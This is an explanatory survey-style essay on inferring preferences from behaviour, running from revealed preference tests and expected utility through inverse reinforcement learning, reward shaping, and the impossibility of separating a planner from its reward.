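All three functions in the table fit the buyer's purchases, because on neither day could he have afforded a basket with a higher utility than the one he bought. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that many utility functions may fit the same finite set of purchases. According to *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014), any transformation that keeps baskets in the same order also passes Afriat's test, much as doubling the commuter's points would leave her favourite road unchanged. But the three functions in the table differ in how they order the buyer's two baskets, and so in which one they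 imply he likes better.

### What passing the test shows

If purchases pass Afriat's test, some concave utility function fits them. Concave roughly means that each extra unit of food adds no more utility than the last. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) explains that assuming concavity adds nothing that a finite set of purchases could contradict. Finding a concave function is therefore no evidence that the shopper's enjoyment really tails off.

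Some tests are also very easy to pass. If prices stay fixed and only the shopper's income changes, her purchases cannot conflict as long as she spends everything, because she can afford the poorer day's basket on the richer day but not the other way round. At the apple and bread prices above, a buyer who each day picked at random among the baskets costing exactly 10 would pass about eight times in nine.

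Economists can also measure how badly a buyer fails. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how far they must shrink each day's budget, when working out what else the buyer could have afforded, before the conflict disappears. The first buyer scores 0.8, because he spent 10 each day when the other basket cost 8. A buyer who passes the test scores 1, though *Revealed Rationality* points out that a buyer who fails can also score 1 if one of the comparisons is between baskets that cost exactly the same.

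Even a demanding test does not show why the buyer bought the food. The second buyer could be shopping for a sick neighbour, or he could be following the rule "buy two of each and spend the rest on whatever is cheaper", which would produce his purchases on both days. In either case a utility function would fit his purchases, whether or not he likes apples or bread. The function may still help to predict what he buys next week if he is still shopping for the neighbour or following the rule.

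### How much is an umbrella worth?

So far the buyer has known what he was getting. Most choices also depend on what a person expects to happen. Suppose Anna will pay at most 2 for an umbrella for the day. If the umbrella would keep her completely dry and she has no other use for it, then:

chance of rain × how much she minds getting wet = 2

A woman who will pay at most 2 for an umbrella may think rain is 20 per cent likely and value staying dry at 10, or think it is 50 per cent likely and value staying dry at 4. Like the infant's looking time, the price she will pay gives the observer one equation with two unknowns, here her forecast and her dislike of getting wet. Watching her buy umbrellas every morning would not help if both stayed the same.

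An observer might learn more from a different choice, such as whether to buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. If Anna thinks rain is 20 per cent likely, she should pay up to 0.20 for the ticket. Ben, who also pays up to 2 for the umbrella but thinks rain is 50 per cent likely, should pay up to 0.50. The ticket offers both the same small prize, so how much they mind getting wet does not affect what they should pay for it.

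In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage turned this idea into a general theory. He described a choice as an act that leads to different outcomes in different states of the world, such as rain or sunshine, and laid down axioms for consistent choices among acts. One of them says that if two acts lead to the same outcome in some state, that state should not affect the choice between them. Savage proved that anyone who obeys his axioms chooses as if maximising:

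expected utility = Σ p(state) × u(outcome in that state)

The sum is over all the states. A person's complete choices fit only one set of probabilities p and one utility function u, apart from u's zero point and unit. This seems to solve the umbrella problem completely, since choices alone would reveal both what Anna expects and what she wants.

The separation works only if an outcome has the same utility in every state. Cara spends her money at a street market that mostly closes in the rain, so a coin is worth a quarter as much to her on a wet day. She thinks rain is 50 per cent likely. If one unit of utility is the value of a coin to her on a dry day, getting wet lowers her utility by 2.5.

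| | Chance of rain | How bad getting wet is | Value of a coin in the rain | Most they pay for the umbrella | Most they pay for the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Ben | 50% | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Cara | 50% | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.20 |

Without an umbrella, Cara's expected loss is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. If she pays 2 for one, her loss is 2 if it is dry but only 0.5 if it rains, which also averages 1.25. The ticket is worth less to her than to Ben because it pays out on rainy days, when she has little use for money. An observer using Savage's method would conclude that Cara thinks rain is only 20 per cent likely.

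To get Cara's numbers from Anna's, we multiply Anna's probability of rain by 4, which gives 0.8, and divide all her utilities in the rain by 4. The probability of a dry day is also 0.8, so the two probabilities now add up to 1.6, and we divide both by 1.6 to get 0.5 each. The first step leaves every product of probability and utility unchanged, and the second divides every option's expected utility by 1.6, so the ranking of the options stays the same. The same method works with any positive factor in place of 4.

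Anna and Cara therefore make the same choice among any umbrellas, tickets or insurance policies an observer offers them. If both learned that rain was certain, both would pay 10 for an umbrella. Cara also obeys all of Savage's axioms, since she chooses exactly as Anna does. More generally, Drèze (2018) notes in *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences* that only the products of probabilities and utility scales matter to decisions in standard models.

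Utilities that change with the state are common. For example, someone deciding whether to buy health insurance may value money quite differently when ill. Drèze separates beliefs from utilities using actions that change how likely a state is, such as fitting a better lock to make a burglary less likely. His method still assumes, roughly, that taking the action doesn't alter how much the person gains from one outcome over another.

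### Choice and motive

The economist Amartya Sen objected to the whole approach on different grounds. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he argued that a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, of which the person's own welfare may be only one. His example was two prisoners held apart, each of whom can confess or stay silent. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if both stay silent than if both confess.

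Suppose the two prisoners stay silent because they follow a rule against informing on a friend. An observer who infers their preferences directly from their behaviour will conclude that neither cares most about getting a short sentence. But they may want a short sentence as much as anyone and still follow the rule.

A defender of revealed preference can answer that the prisoners' preferences, all things considered, include the rule. On that definition they did prefer silence, but the observer has learned little about what they want for themselves. Silva-Leander and Seth (2017), in *Revealed Preferences with Plural Motives*, built part of Sen's criticism into a formal model where choices come from both self-interest and morality.

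Motives also affect whether a choice counts as inconsistent. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory defines consistency in terms of choices alone, without reference to motives. In one of Sen's later examples, a guest who would take an apple from a full bowl takes nothing when only one is left. The guest's preference for an apple over nothing seems to reverse, but the guest is only being polite. Dowding (2002), in *Revealed Preference and External Reference*, agrees with Sen that an observer has to look at motives to recognise inconsistency.

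*Private and Public Preferences* (1990) distinguishes preferring to join a riot from wanting a new government. Someone who joins a riot against the government trivially shows that they would rather riot than not. It doesn't follow that they want a new government, since they may have joined because staying out looked dangerous.

Likewise, an infant that watches the unequal scene for 12 seconds shows at most that it would rather look than turn away. An economist could call this a revealed preference for looking, but it is not a preference for unequal sharing.

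### Can preferences just be patterns of choice?

Some economists avoid these difficulties by saying that a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices, so there is no hidden state to get wrong. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) that economists should abandon this notion of revealed preference. In his view, its defenders had turned a reasonable wish for testable theories into a ban on mentioning mental states.

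His main argument is that a choice reveals a preference only if the observer already knows what the person believes. In an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes that it is closed. Anyone who infers their preferences from where they eat will get Tony's backwards, and will wrongly predict that he will keep eating at Bella Napoli once he finds out that Vesuvio is open.

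People also have preferences about things they can't choose. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* mentions someone who would rather that no hurricane struck Puerto Rico. This matters most in games, where a player must compare outcomes that depend on other players' moves. A voter can choose only how to vote, but to predict that vote, an observer needs to know whom the voter wants to win.

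Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists need some information about beliefs, but argues that they need it only to describe the options. On her approach, Tony chose Bella Napoli from a list that left out Vesuvio, because he believed those were his options, rather than choosing between two open restaurants. Once the economist has described the options as Tony saw them, his preferences can still be just the pattern in his choices.

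Beck sets out two conditions that Thoma places on these descriptions. They must fit the person's beliefs about the options, as long as those beliefs are consistent. They must also include any feature that would change the person's choice if the person believed it was present rather than absent. If Tony would go to Bella Napoli whatever colour he thought its tablecloths were, the description leaves out the colour.

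Thoma sees several advantages in this. Economists would not have to take sides between disputed theories of how people make decisions, and they could use the same model for people who decide in different ways.

Beck replies that the second condition brings preferences back under another name. The obvious reason the closure matters to Tony and the tablecloths don't is that he cares only about the closure, so an economist who knows which features to include already knows something about what moves him. This is a fair criticism, but Thoma could answer that an economist can find out which features matter by varying them one at a time and watching what Tony does, without any theory of why he does it. That would take many observations, and the economist would have to know what Tony believed each time.

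An example from Thoma shows the problem with observing too few choices. A woman drinks coffee on most days but tea before an important meeting, to keep calm. Beck points out that if an economist has watched her only on quiet days, "she always prefers coffee" fits every observed choice. That claim is acceptable if a preference is only a summary of past choices. But if a preference is meant to describe whatever in her produces the choices, the claim is false, because she will choose tea before her next important meeting.

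Beck also objects that if preferring coffee just means choosing it, then saying that someone preferred coffee cannot explain why they chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation can work by showing that many separate facts fit one pattern, without naming a cause. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, instead treat preferences and beliefs as real but unobserved, like electrons in physics, and argue that this view fits scientific practice best.

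Thoma's defence is strongest for problems like the apples and loaves, where buyer and economist read the same price labels and the economist only wants to predict purchases in a similar market. It is much less useful when the buyer's beliefs are in doubt, because the economist has to work out those beliefs before describing the options. Researchers who study infants can't start from a description of the scene as the infant sees it, since that is part of what they are trying to find out.

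Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that choices would not reveal preferences even if we knew the person's beliefs, because beliefs and preferences together are not enough to produce a choice. The commuter who takes the long road only out of habit is one example.

### Asking people what they expect

The most direct way to find out what Anna, Ben and Cara expect is to ask them. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) recommends this as a general remedy for the problem that many combinations of preferences and expectations can account for the same choices. It notes that economists usually deal with this problem by assuming particular expectations. In dynamic discrete choice, a branch of economics described by Rawat and Rust, economists often assume that people's forecasts match how often things happen.

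Manski prefers to ask people to state their expectations as probabilities, with questions such as "What is the percentage chance that it will rain today?" Economists have increasingly used survey questions of this kind since the early 1990s, usually about important events in people's own lives. Suppose a student leaves school at 16. She may care little about money, or she may want to be rich but expect another two years of school to add almost nothing to her pay. Asking her what she expects to earn with and without those years would help researchers tell which. Manski adds that researchers can use such answers to check their assumptions about what people expect, or to do without those assumptions.

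If Anna says 20 per cent and Ben says 50, the umbrella equation gives 10 for how much Anna minds getting wet and 4 for Ben. Asking even distinguishes Anna from Cara, which no choice between tickets or umbrellas could do. But if Anna carelessly says 10 per cent when she thinks 20, the observer will conclude that she minds getting wet twice as much as she does.

People's answers can also change from one moment to the next. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* (2020), a preliminary paper, Friedman and Ward asked people several times how they thought an opponent would play the same game, without telling them how anyone had played. The large majority gave varying answers, and the researchers argue that neither learning nor measurement error can explain this. If the beliefs themselves fluctuate, the belief someone reports may differ from the one behind a choice they make at another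 time.

Paying people according to how accurate they turn out to be can encourage careful answers. Under the usual payment schemes, someone who values money equally whatever happens earns the most on average by reporting their real probability. But a payment that depends on the weather is also a bet, and Cara would do best to say 20 per cent because she has little use for the money she would win by being right about rain. An unpaid question avoids this problem, though the observer then has to trust that she is honest and knows her own mind.

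### What to do when choices conflict

Governments often want to know which policy would leave people better off by their own standards. If people choose consistently, an economist can use their choices as the guide. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond revealed preference*, propose a rule for people who don't. Under their rule, one option counts as better for someone than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

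Suppose a man picks salad over cake when he orders lunch in the morning, but cake over salad when he orders at noon. He never takes the stale sandwich if either of the others is on offer. Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks both salad and cake above the sandwich, but does not rank them against each other. A canteen would be doing him a favour by replacing the sandwich with either, but the rule would not support banning cake for his own good.

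They show that under weak assumptions this ranking never goes in a circle, even if the choices do. They also show that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling what people choose. But their criterion may rank very few options, because a single odd choice is enough to remove a comparison. If the man once took the sandwich on a whim when salad was on offer, we could no longer use the rule to conclude that salad was better for him.

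Bernheim stresses that this approach defines welfare directly by choice, not by well-being or the aims behind people's actions. The economist therefore doesn't have to decide whether the man really wants the salad or the cake, but the approach has trouble with mistaken beliefs. Beck repeats Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a full spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado. If Sam could have had bread instead, the rule would not let an economist say that he would have been better off with the bread. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to set aside choices in which people misunderstood their options, but doing so here requires evidence of what Sam thought was on the spoon.

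## Inverse reinforcement learning and the rewards it cannot tell apart

People do many things mainly for what comes later. A driver may turn into an ugly side street because it leads to a faster road. An observer who judged that turn by itself might conclude that he likes ugly streets. An observer using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the agent looks ahead, and tries to work out what the agent wants from a whole series of actions.

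### A cat, a kitchen and a garden

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. Suppose a cat can be in one of two states, the kitchen or the garden, with a cat flap between them. Each minute the cat chooses between two actions, staying where it is or going through the flap. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. For now the flap always works, so these probabilities are all 0 or 1.

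The cat's reward is 1 for each minute in the garden and 0 for each minute in the kitchen, whatever it does next. A discount factor, written β, makes later rewards count for less. If β is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 when the cat waits one minute for it and as 0.81 when it waits two.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. If the cat came in because it had been out for an hour, the observer would need more states, such as "in the garden for 59 minutes".

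A cat that stays in the garden for ever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From the kitchen, going out and staying out is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting a minute before going out is worth only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the best policy is to go out at once and stay there. Reinforcement learning finds a good policy from a known reward, while IRL infers the reward from observed behaviour.

### Why a reward of zero fits everything

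Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this inverse problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed policy was the best one for the agent, and described all the reward functions that would make it so. When rewards depend only on the state, the agent gets the current state's reward whatever it does, so only the next state can make one action better than another. The agent's action in each state must therefore lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any other action would. The lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Oh, derive this condition.

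Suppose the observer sees the cat go out and stay out. If a minute in the kitchen is worth x and a minute in the garden is worth y, the garden has a value of 10y and the kitchen has a value of x + 9y. The cat's policy is the best one if 10y is at least x + 9y, which simplifies to y ≥ x. The observer learns that the cat likes the garden at least as much as the kitchen.

Different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent that moves from one place to another may like the new place or dislike the old one. If an agent moves from the kitchen to the garden, rewards of 1 for the garden and 0 for the kitchen fit the move no better than 0 for the garden and −1 for the kitchen.

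Rewards of 0 for both also fit. If the cat's reward is 0 whatever it does, every policy is optimal. A reward of zero is therefore consistent with any behaviour by any agent, and is useless for predicting what the agent will do.

Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out zero, but there is no particular reason to think a cat's preferences are as strong as the data allow. Rawat and Rust describe another objection, made by Brian Ziebart and colleagues, that real behaviour is noisy and sometimes poor. If the cat usually goes out but sometimes stays in, its behaviour is optimal only if x equals y. The observer would have to conclude that a cat that obviously likes the garden doesn't care where it is.

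### Maximum-entropy IRL

In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximum-entropy IRL, which makes better actions more likely but not certain:

probability of an action ∝ exp(value of the action / noise)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". With very little noise the agent almost always takes the best action, and with a lot of noise it acts nearly at random. The value of an action is its reward plus β times the average value of the state it leads to. The value of a state combines the values of all the actions available there:

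value of a state = noise × log( Σ exp(value of an action / noise) )

These values follow the researchers' 2010 version, which also deals properly with actions whose results are uncertain.

Suppose the noise is 1. The cat can reach the same two places from wherever it is, so being in the garden is worth 1 more than being in the kitchen, and choosing to be in the garden next minute is worth 0.9 more than choosing the kitchen. The formula implies that the cat will choose the garden about 71 per cent of the time, from either place. A reward of zero would imply 50 per cent, so a zero reward no longer fits every pattern of behaviour.

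To fit such a model, researchers first choose features, which are quantities the agent might care about, such as minutes in the garden or miles of motorway. Many policies would give the same total for each feature. The formula gives the one with the highest entropy, roughly the one that spreads its choices most evenly, so that researchers assume as little as possible beyond the totals they observed.

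In the cat's case the only feature is minutes in the garden, and the researcher wants to estimate w, the reward for one of them. Starting from the kitchen, a cat that went straight out and stayed out would have a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 9 minutes. The real cat chooses the garden 71 per cent of the time, so its total is about 6.4. The researcher then follows these steps:

1. Guess a value for w, such as 0.
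2. Work backwards from later rewards to earlier ones to find the value of each action, and from these the policy. If w is 0, the cat should choose the garden half the time.
3. Work forwards from the kitchen to find the total that this policy would produce, which is 4.5 minutes.
4. Compare this with the observed total and adjust w to reduce the gap. The gap is 1.9, and adding half of it to w gives 0.95.

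The researcher then returns to step 2 with the new value. The next two rounds give 0.99 and 1.00, at which point the predicted and observed totals match.

Ziebart's team used the method to study taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh. Rawat and Rust report a success rate of nearly 80 per cent on routes that the team had held back from the fitting.

### Three rewards for one cat

The loop found the right answer because the researcher assumed that only minutes in the garden mattered. Without that assumption, many other rewards fit just as well. Rawat and Rust trace the general result to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues on what they called potential-based reward shaping. Give each state any number you like, written Φ and called its potential, and change the reward as follows:

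new reward = old reward + β × E[Φ(next state)] − Φ(state)

Here E means the average over the possible next states. The new reward produces the same policy as the old one, whatever numbers you chose.

Suppose the kitchen has a potential of 0 and the garden has a potential of 10. Going out then gains 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Staying in the garden loses 1, because 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and coming in loses 10. The table calls the original the garden reward and the changed version the flap reward:

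| What the cat does | Change from the potential | Garden reward | Flap reward | Habit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.24 |
| Goes out | +9 | 0 | 9 | −0.34 |
| Stays in the garden | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.34 |
| Comes in | −10 | 1 | −9 | −1.24 |

The extra 9 for going out doesn't make the cat go out more often, because later losses always cancel it. If the cat comes in a minute later, it loses 10, which is worth 9 at the time it went out. If it stays in the garden for ever, it loses 1 every minute, and those losses are also worth 9 in total. Any mixture of the two gives the same total.

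The habit reward comes from a different potential. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always use the logarithm of how often the agent does something as the reward for doing it. This reward fits any behaviour perfectly, which amounts to assuming that the cat likes doing whatever it tends to do.

These rewards describe cats with very different tastes. Under the garden reward, the cat enjoys being outside. Under the flap reward, it loves going out and hates coming in, but gets nothing from being outside. With a potential of 100 for the garden, the cat would get a reward of −9 for every minute outside, and would stay there only because coming in would give it −99. All these cats would choose the garden 71 per cent of the time.

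As long as the flap works, the cat's behaviour reveals how it ranks whole futures. Shaping shifts the total reward by the same amount for every future that starts in the same place, so it can't change their order. But we still can't tell how much of a future's value belongs to each minute or action.

### What happens when the flap is locked

Now suppose the owner sets the flap to let the cat in but not out. The cat has had time to learn that if it pushes the flap from inside, it stays in the kitchen.

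Under the garden reward, pushing and staying put are now equally good, so the cat should push half the time. Under the flap reward, the cat still gets 9 for each attempt, so it should push more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The habit reward predicts that it will go on pushing 71 per cent of the time. No amount of data from the old arrangement could have shown which prediction was right.

The problem arises because the fitted reward gives the cat the 9 for pushing the flap, even if the push fails. If the cat got the 9 only for arriving in the garden, a failed push would earn nothing, and the flap reward would again predict the same behaviour as the garden reward. But while the flap worked, every push led to the garden, so the observer could not tell whether the cat enjoyed pushing or arriving.

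Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot called an "ant". An ant trained by a method that mixes up the reward with the way the body moves failed completely. With a reward from the researchers' own method, which tries to separate the two, the ant learned to crawl in a new way.

Fu and colleagues proved that their method recovers the true reward, apart from a constant, when each action has only one possible result in a given state and rewards depend only on the state. The second condition rules out both the flap reward and the habit reward for the cat, because each gives different amounts for staying in the kitchen and leaving it. But that condition is a strong assumption. Cats may enjoy going through flaps, and Rawat and Rust note that in economics the benefit of a choice usually depends on the action itself.

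Some predictions are safe even when the reward is uncertain. If the owner puts down food that makes each minute in the kitchen worth 0.5 more, all three rewards predict that the cat will choose the garden about 61 per cent of the time. The food adds the same known amount to each reward and does not change the flap, so the potentials still cancel. Rawat and Rust cite recent research on which predictions have this property. These include some about welfare as well as behaviour, so an economist may be able to give useful advice without knowing exactly what people want.

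### The economists' version

Economists developed much the same model before computer scientists did, under the name dynamic discrete choice. John Rust, who co-wrote the August 2026 survey, published an influential version in 1987. In this approach, the cat always does what is best for it at that moment, but its behaviour looks random because the observer can't see some of its passing reasons, such as a bird on the lawn. In maximum-entropy IRL, the policy itself is random, as though the cat valued a bit of variety for its own sake.

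*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models predict the same behaviour if the hidden reasons follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, with a matching scale. Records of the cat's movements therefore can't show whether it had a reason for each one or was choosing partly at random.

Economists have been especially careful to count what the data can reveal. With the noise fixed at 1, the cat has four unknown rewards, one for each action in each place. The observer sees only two independent numbers, how often the cat leaves the kitchen and how often it leaves the garden. In general, n states with k actions each give n × k unknown rewards but only n × (k − 1) independent choice probabilities. The observer is always short by one number per state, which corresponds exactly to the potential, because the potential can take any value in each state.

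Watching for longer would not separate rewards that produce the same behaviour, just as testing a million infants would not separate liking from surprise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how quickly estimates improve when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They showed that the squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, so four times as many cut it to about a quarter. But their error measure excludes differences between rewards that behaviour can't reveal.

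Economists often fill in the missing numbers by assuming that they already know the reward for one action in each state. In 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar set out what economists can recover from behaviour under such assumptions. For example, an economist might assume for convenience that staying put is worth 0 in both places. The other two rewards must then be 9 for going out and −9 for coming in, which gives the flap reward. The model would fit the cat's behaviour perfectly, but its prediction for the locked flap would be badly wrong if the cat really liked the garden.

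Assuming that one reward is known is sometimes easier to defend. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang of people who read fiction in instalments. Readers can give up on a story at any time, and the researchers assumed that doing so is worth 0 and leads to no further reward. This let them separate how much readers enjoyed the current episode from how much they looked forward to later ones. They concluded that making weaker episodes free can keep keen readers going and increase later sales. The assumption is plausible, though a reader who gives up to start a better story does gain something.

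### A wrong belief can look like a strange desire

So far the observer has assumed that the cat knows how the flap works. Dropping that assumption adds four unknowns, which are how likely the cat thinks each action in each place is to leave it in the garden. The discount factor is often unknown too, which makes nine unknowns and only two observed numbers.

Economists usually assume that an agent's forecasts match how often things happen, which they call rational expectations. This lets them estimate the transition probabilities from the data and treat those estimates as the agent's beliefs. Rawat and Rust warn that newer methods that never estimate the transition probabilities still rely on this assumption, though less obviously.

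Suppose the owner locked the flap this morning and the cat hasn't noticed. It still pushes the flap 71 per cent of the time, because it likes the garden and expects to get there. An observer who assumes the cat knows the flap is locked will see it favour one of two actions that have the same result. The observer must then conclude that the cat likes pushing the flap by 0.9 more than it likes sitting still, mistaking a false belief about the lock for a preference.

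In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review research on how people choose routes and daily activities. They warn that a flexible reward can absorb errors in the data and the effects of options that weren't available. If a driver never takes a certain street because it is closed, a model that treats the street as open may give it a low reward, as if she disliked it. The same could happen if the street is open but she thinks it is closed.

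### Recovering beliefs from tennis serves

Choices often reveal only a combination of what people expect and what they want, as the example of the umbrella buyers in the previous section showed. An observer who already knows what someone wants can try to work out what that person expects. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) does this with professional tennis players, who presumably want to win.

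A server can aim to the receiver's left or right, or straight at the body. To choose well, the server needs to know how likely each serve is to land in and, if it does, to win the point. The researchers estimated these chances from a public database of hard-court matches, allowing them to depend on the score and on where the server had aimed the previous two first serves.

If both players used perfect strategies, the server would have the same chance of winning the game whichever direction he served, since otherwise he should use the better direction more often. For most of the top players, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic, the chances were not equal. The researchers calculated that with the best choice of directions, Nadal would win 91.5 per cent of his service games against Djokovic instead of 71 per cent. They don't recommend that he try it, because the calculation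 assumes that Djokovic wouldn't adapt, and he eventually would.

Tennis scoring magnifies the effect of small mistakes. A server who raises his share of points from 50 to 55 per cent raises his share of games from 50 to 62.3 per cent.

An observer who assumed that Nadal knew his exact chances might conclude that he cared about something other than winning, such as enjoying wide serves. Anderson and colleagues instead assumed that the players wanted to win, and asked what each would have to believe for his serves to make sense. They concluded that the players' mistakes came mainly from wrong beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, rather than from an inability to work out the best serve given those beliefs.

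This conclusion depends on which kind of winning the players cared about. The researchers compared the goals of winning the whole service game, the current point and just the current serve. Winning the point usually fitted best. They nearly always rejected winning the game because it required the players to be too pessimistic about their chances, compared with the researchers' own estimates. So even here, where everyone agrees roughly what the players want, the inferred beliefs depend on the exact goal assumed. Rejecting a goal because it implies overly pessimistic beliefs also requires assuming that players' beliefs are at least somewhat realistic.

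The choice between winning points and winning games may matter less than it seems. Anderson and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, if winning a point is always better than losing it, the best strategy for each point is also the best strategy for the game.

### Watching the same agent in different environments

The three rewards predict different behaviour when the flap is locked, so locking it can help an observer choose between them. In 2016 Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that if an observer could change an agent's environment at will and watch how it responded, a fairly small number of experiments would reveal the reward as fully as behaviour ever can. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied agents that choose with some noise, as in maximum-entropy IRL. They described all the rewards that fit a given policy in one environment, and showed that two sufficiently different environments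 are enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Two different discount factors can also be enough.

The cat's locked flap meets the condition. If the cat pushes half the time when it knows the flap is locked, the reward for pushing must equal the reward for staying put. The kitchen and the garden must then have the same potential, which rules out the flap reward and the habit reward. Only a constant remains unknown, because adding 5 to the reward for every action in both places would not change what the cat does.

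The environments have to differ in the right way and by enough. Suppose the flap jams on one push in a hundred instead of every time. The cat would then try to go out 71.0 per cent of the time under the garden reward and 71.7 per cent under the flap reward. The observer would have to watch tens of thousands of decisions to tell these apart reliably. In work from 2024 that Rawat and Rust cite, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour found that with limited data, the possible error in the reward depends on how different the environments are, not only on whether they differ.

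The agent must also want the same things in both environments. If the owner locked the flap in December, the cat might care less about the garden than it did in June. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that can change over time, a much harder problem because the reward could differ at every step. They look for rewards that explain the behaviour with the fewest changes, and give an efficient way to find them. This is sensible if preferences are mostly stable, but if an agent's tastes drift from day to day, the method would infer fewer changes than actually occurred.

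Finally, the agent must understand each environment. If the cat hasn't noticed the lock and still pushes 71 per cent of the time, the method will rule out the garden reward and select the habit reward, up to a constant. The extra environment then makes the answer more definite but wrong. An observer can avoid this by waiting for the cat to learn about the lock, provided there is some way to tell when it has.

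Economists can sometimes test their assumptions against a real change. Rawat and Rust describe a 2006 study in which Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted a model using only the control group of a field experiment, then accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. This is good evidence that such models can be close enough to the truth to be useful. In transport research, Tran and colleagues find that there is still limited evidence from actual interventions or from applying a model to a different road network.

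## When the agent may be making mistakes

Many people who smoke every day wish they didn't. An observer who assumes that people do roughly what serves them best, apart from random slips, would watch such a smoker get through thousands of cigarettes and conclude that she values smoking above her health. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use a similar example to show that a model can predict someone's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

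A more careful observer might try to infer both the smoker's preferences and her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that her behaviour alone is never enough to determine both.

### Three infants who look at the same scene

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a planner-reward pair, in which the planner turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy.

Suppose an infant always looks at A, the unequal scene, when it could look at B, the equal one. To keep the example simple, the reward here is for looking at a scene, and surprise plays no part. At least three kinds of pair fit:

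| Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B | What the infant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks whatever has the highest reward | 1 | −1 | Looks at A |
| Picks whatever has the lowest reward | −1 | 1 | Looks at A |
| Picks A and ignores the rewards | Any number | Any number | Looks at A |

The first infant values A. The second values B and reliably acts against its own interests. The third could value either.

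Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function can fit any policy. They need only the third infant's planner to prove it, because that planner produces the same policy whatever the rewards are.

In the previous section, locking the cat flap helped the observer because they already knew how the cat turned rewards into actions. Without that knowledge, new situations may not help. If the second infant takes a sweet food over a bitter one, the observer can say that the infant chose the sweet food because it hates sweet food.

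They also use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a machine could serve someone whose reward function it doesn't know. Regret is the reward the person loses because the machine didn't follow the best policy. Whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

Suppose a machine has to show the infant scene A or scene B. The scene the infant values gives a reward of 1 and the other gives −1, so a wrong choice loses 2. If the machine flips a coin, it loses 1 on average, half the maximum, whichever scene the infant values. If it favours either scene, it loses more than 1 on average for an infant that values the other. The machine therefore can't guarantee an average loss below 1. This bound describes the worst case, not how likely that case is.

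### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The theory that an infant tries to get as little reward as possible seems needlessly complicated, so preferring the simplest theory might appear to solve the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something, called its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy, meaning everything the person would do, is 1,000,000 bits long. In any planner-reward pair that fits this person, applying the planner to the reward produces the policy. If that instruction takes 50 bits, the shortest program for the pair must be at least 999,950 bits long. Otherwise, adding the instruction to it would give a program for the policy shorter than 1,000,000 bits.

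Three "degenerate" pairs, which fit the behaviour but explain nothing about it, come very close to this minimum:

1. The planner ignores the reward and follows the policy. The reward is 0 for everything.
2. The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.
3. The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward is −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.

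Each of these pairs consists of the program for the policy plus a short wrapper. If the wrapper also takes 50 bits, no other pair can be more than 100 bits shorter than these.

Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a sensible pair of planner and reward function from its opposite. If a pair fits the behaviour, so does one with every reward multiplied by −1 and a planner that reverses the sign of the rewards it receives, because the two changes cancel. They also add very little to the program. For example, the behaviour of a mother who loves her children but sometimes loses her temper also fits a mother who hates them and nearly always fails to harm them.

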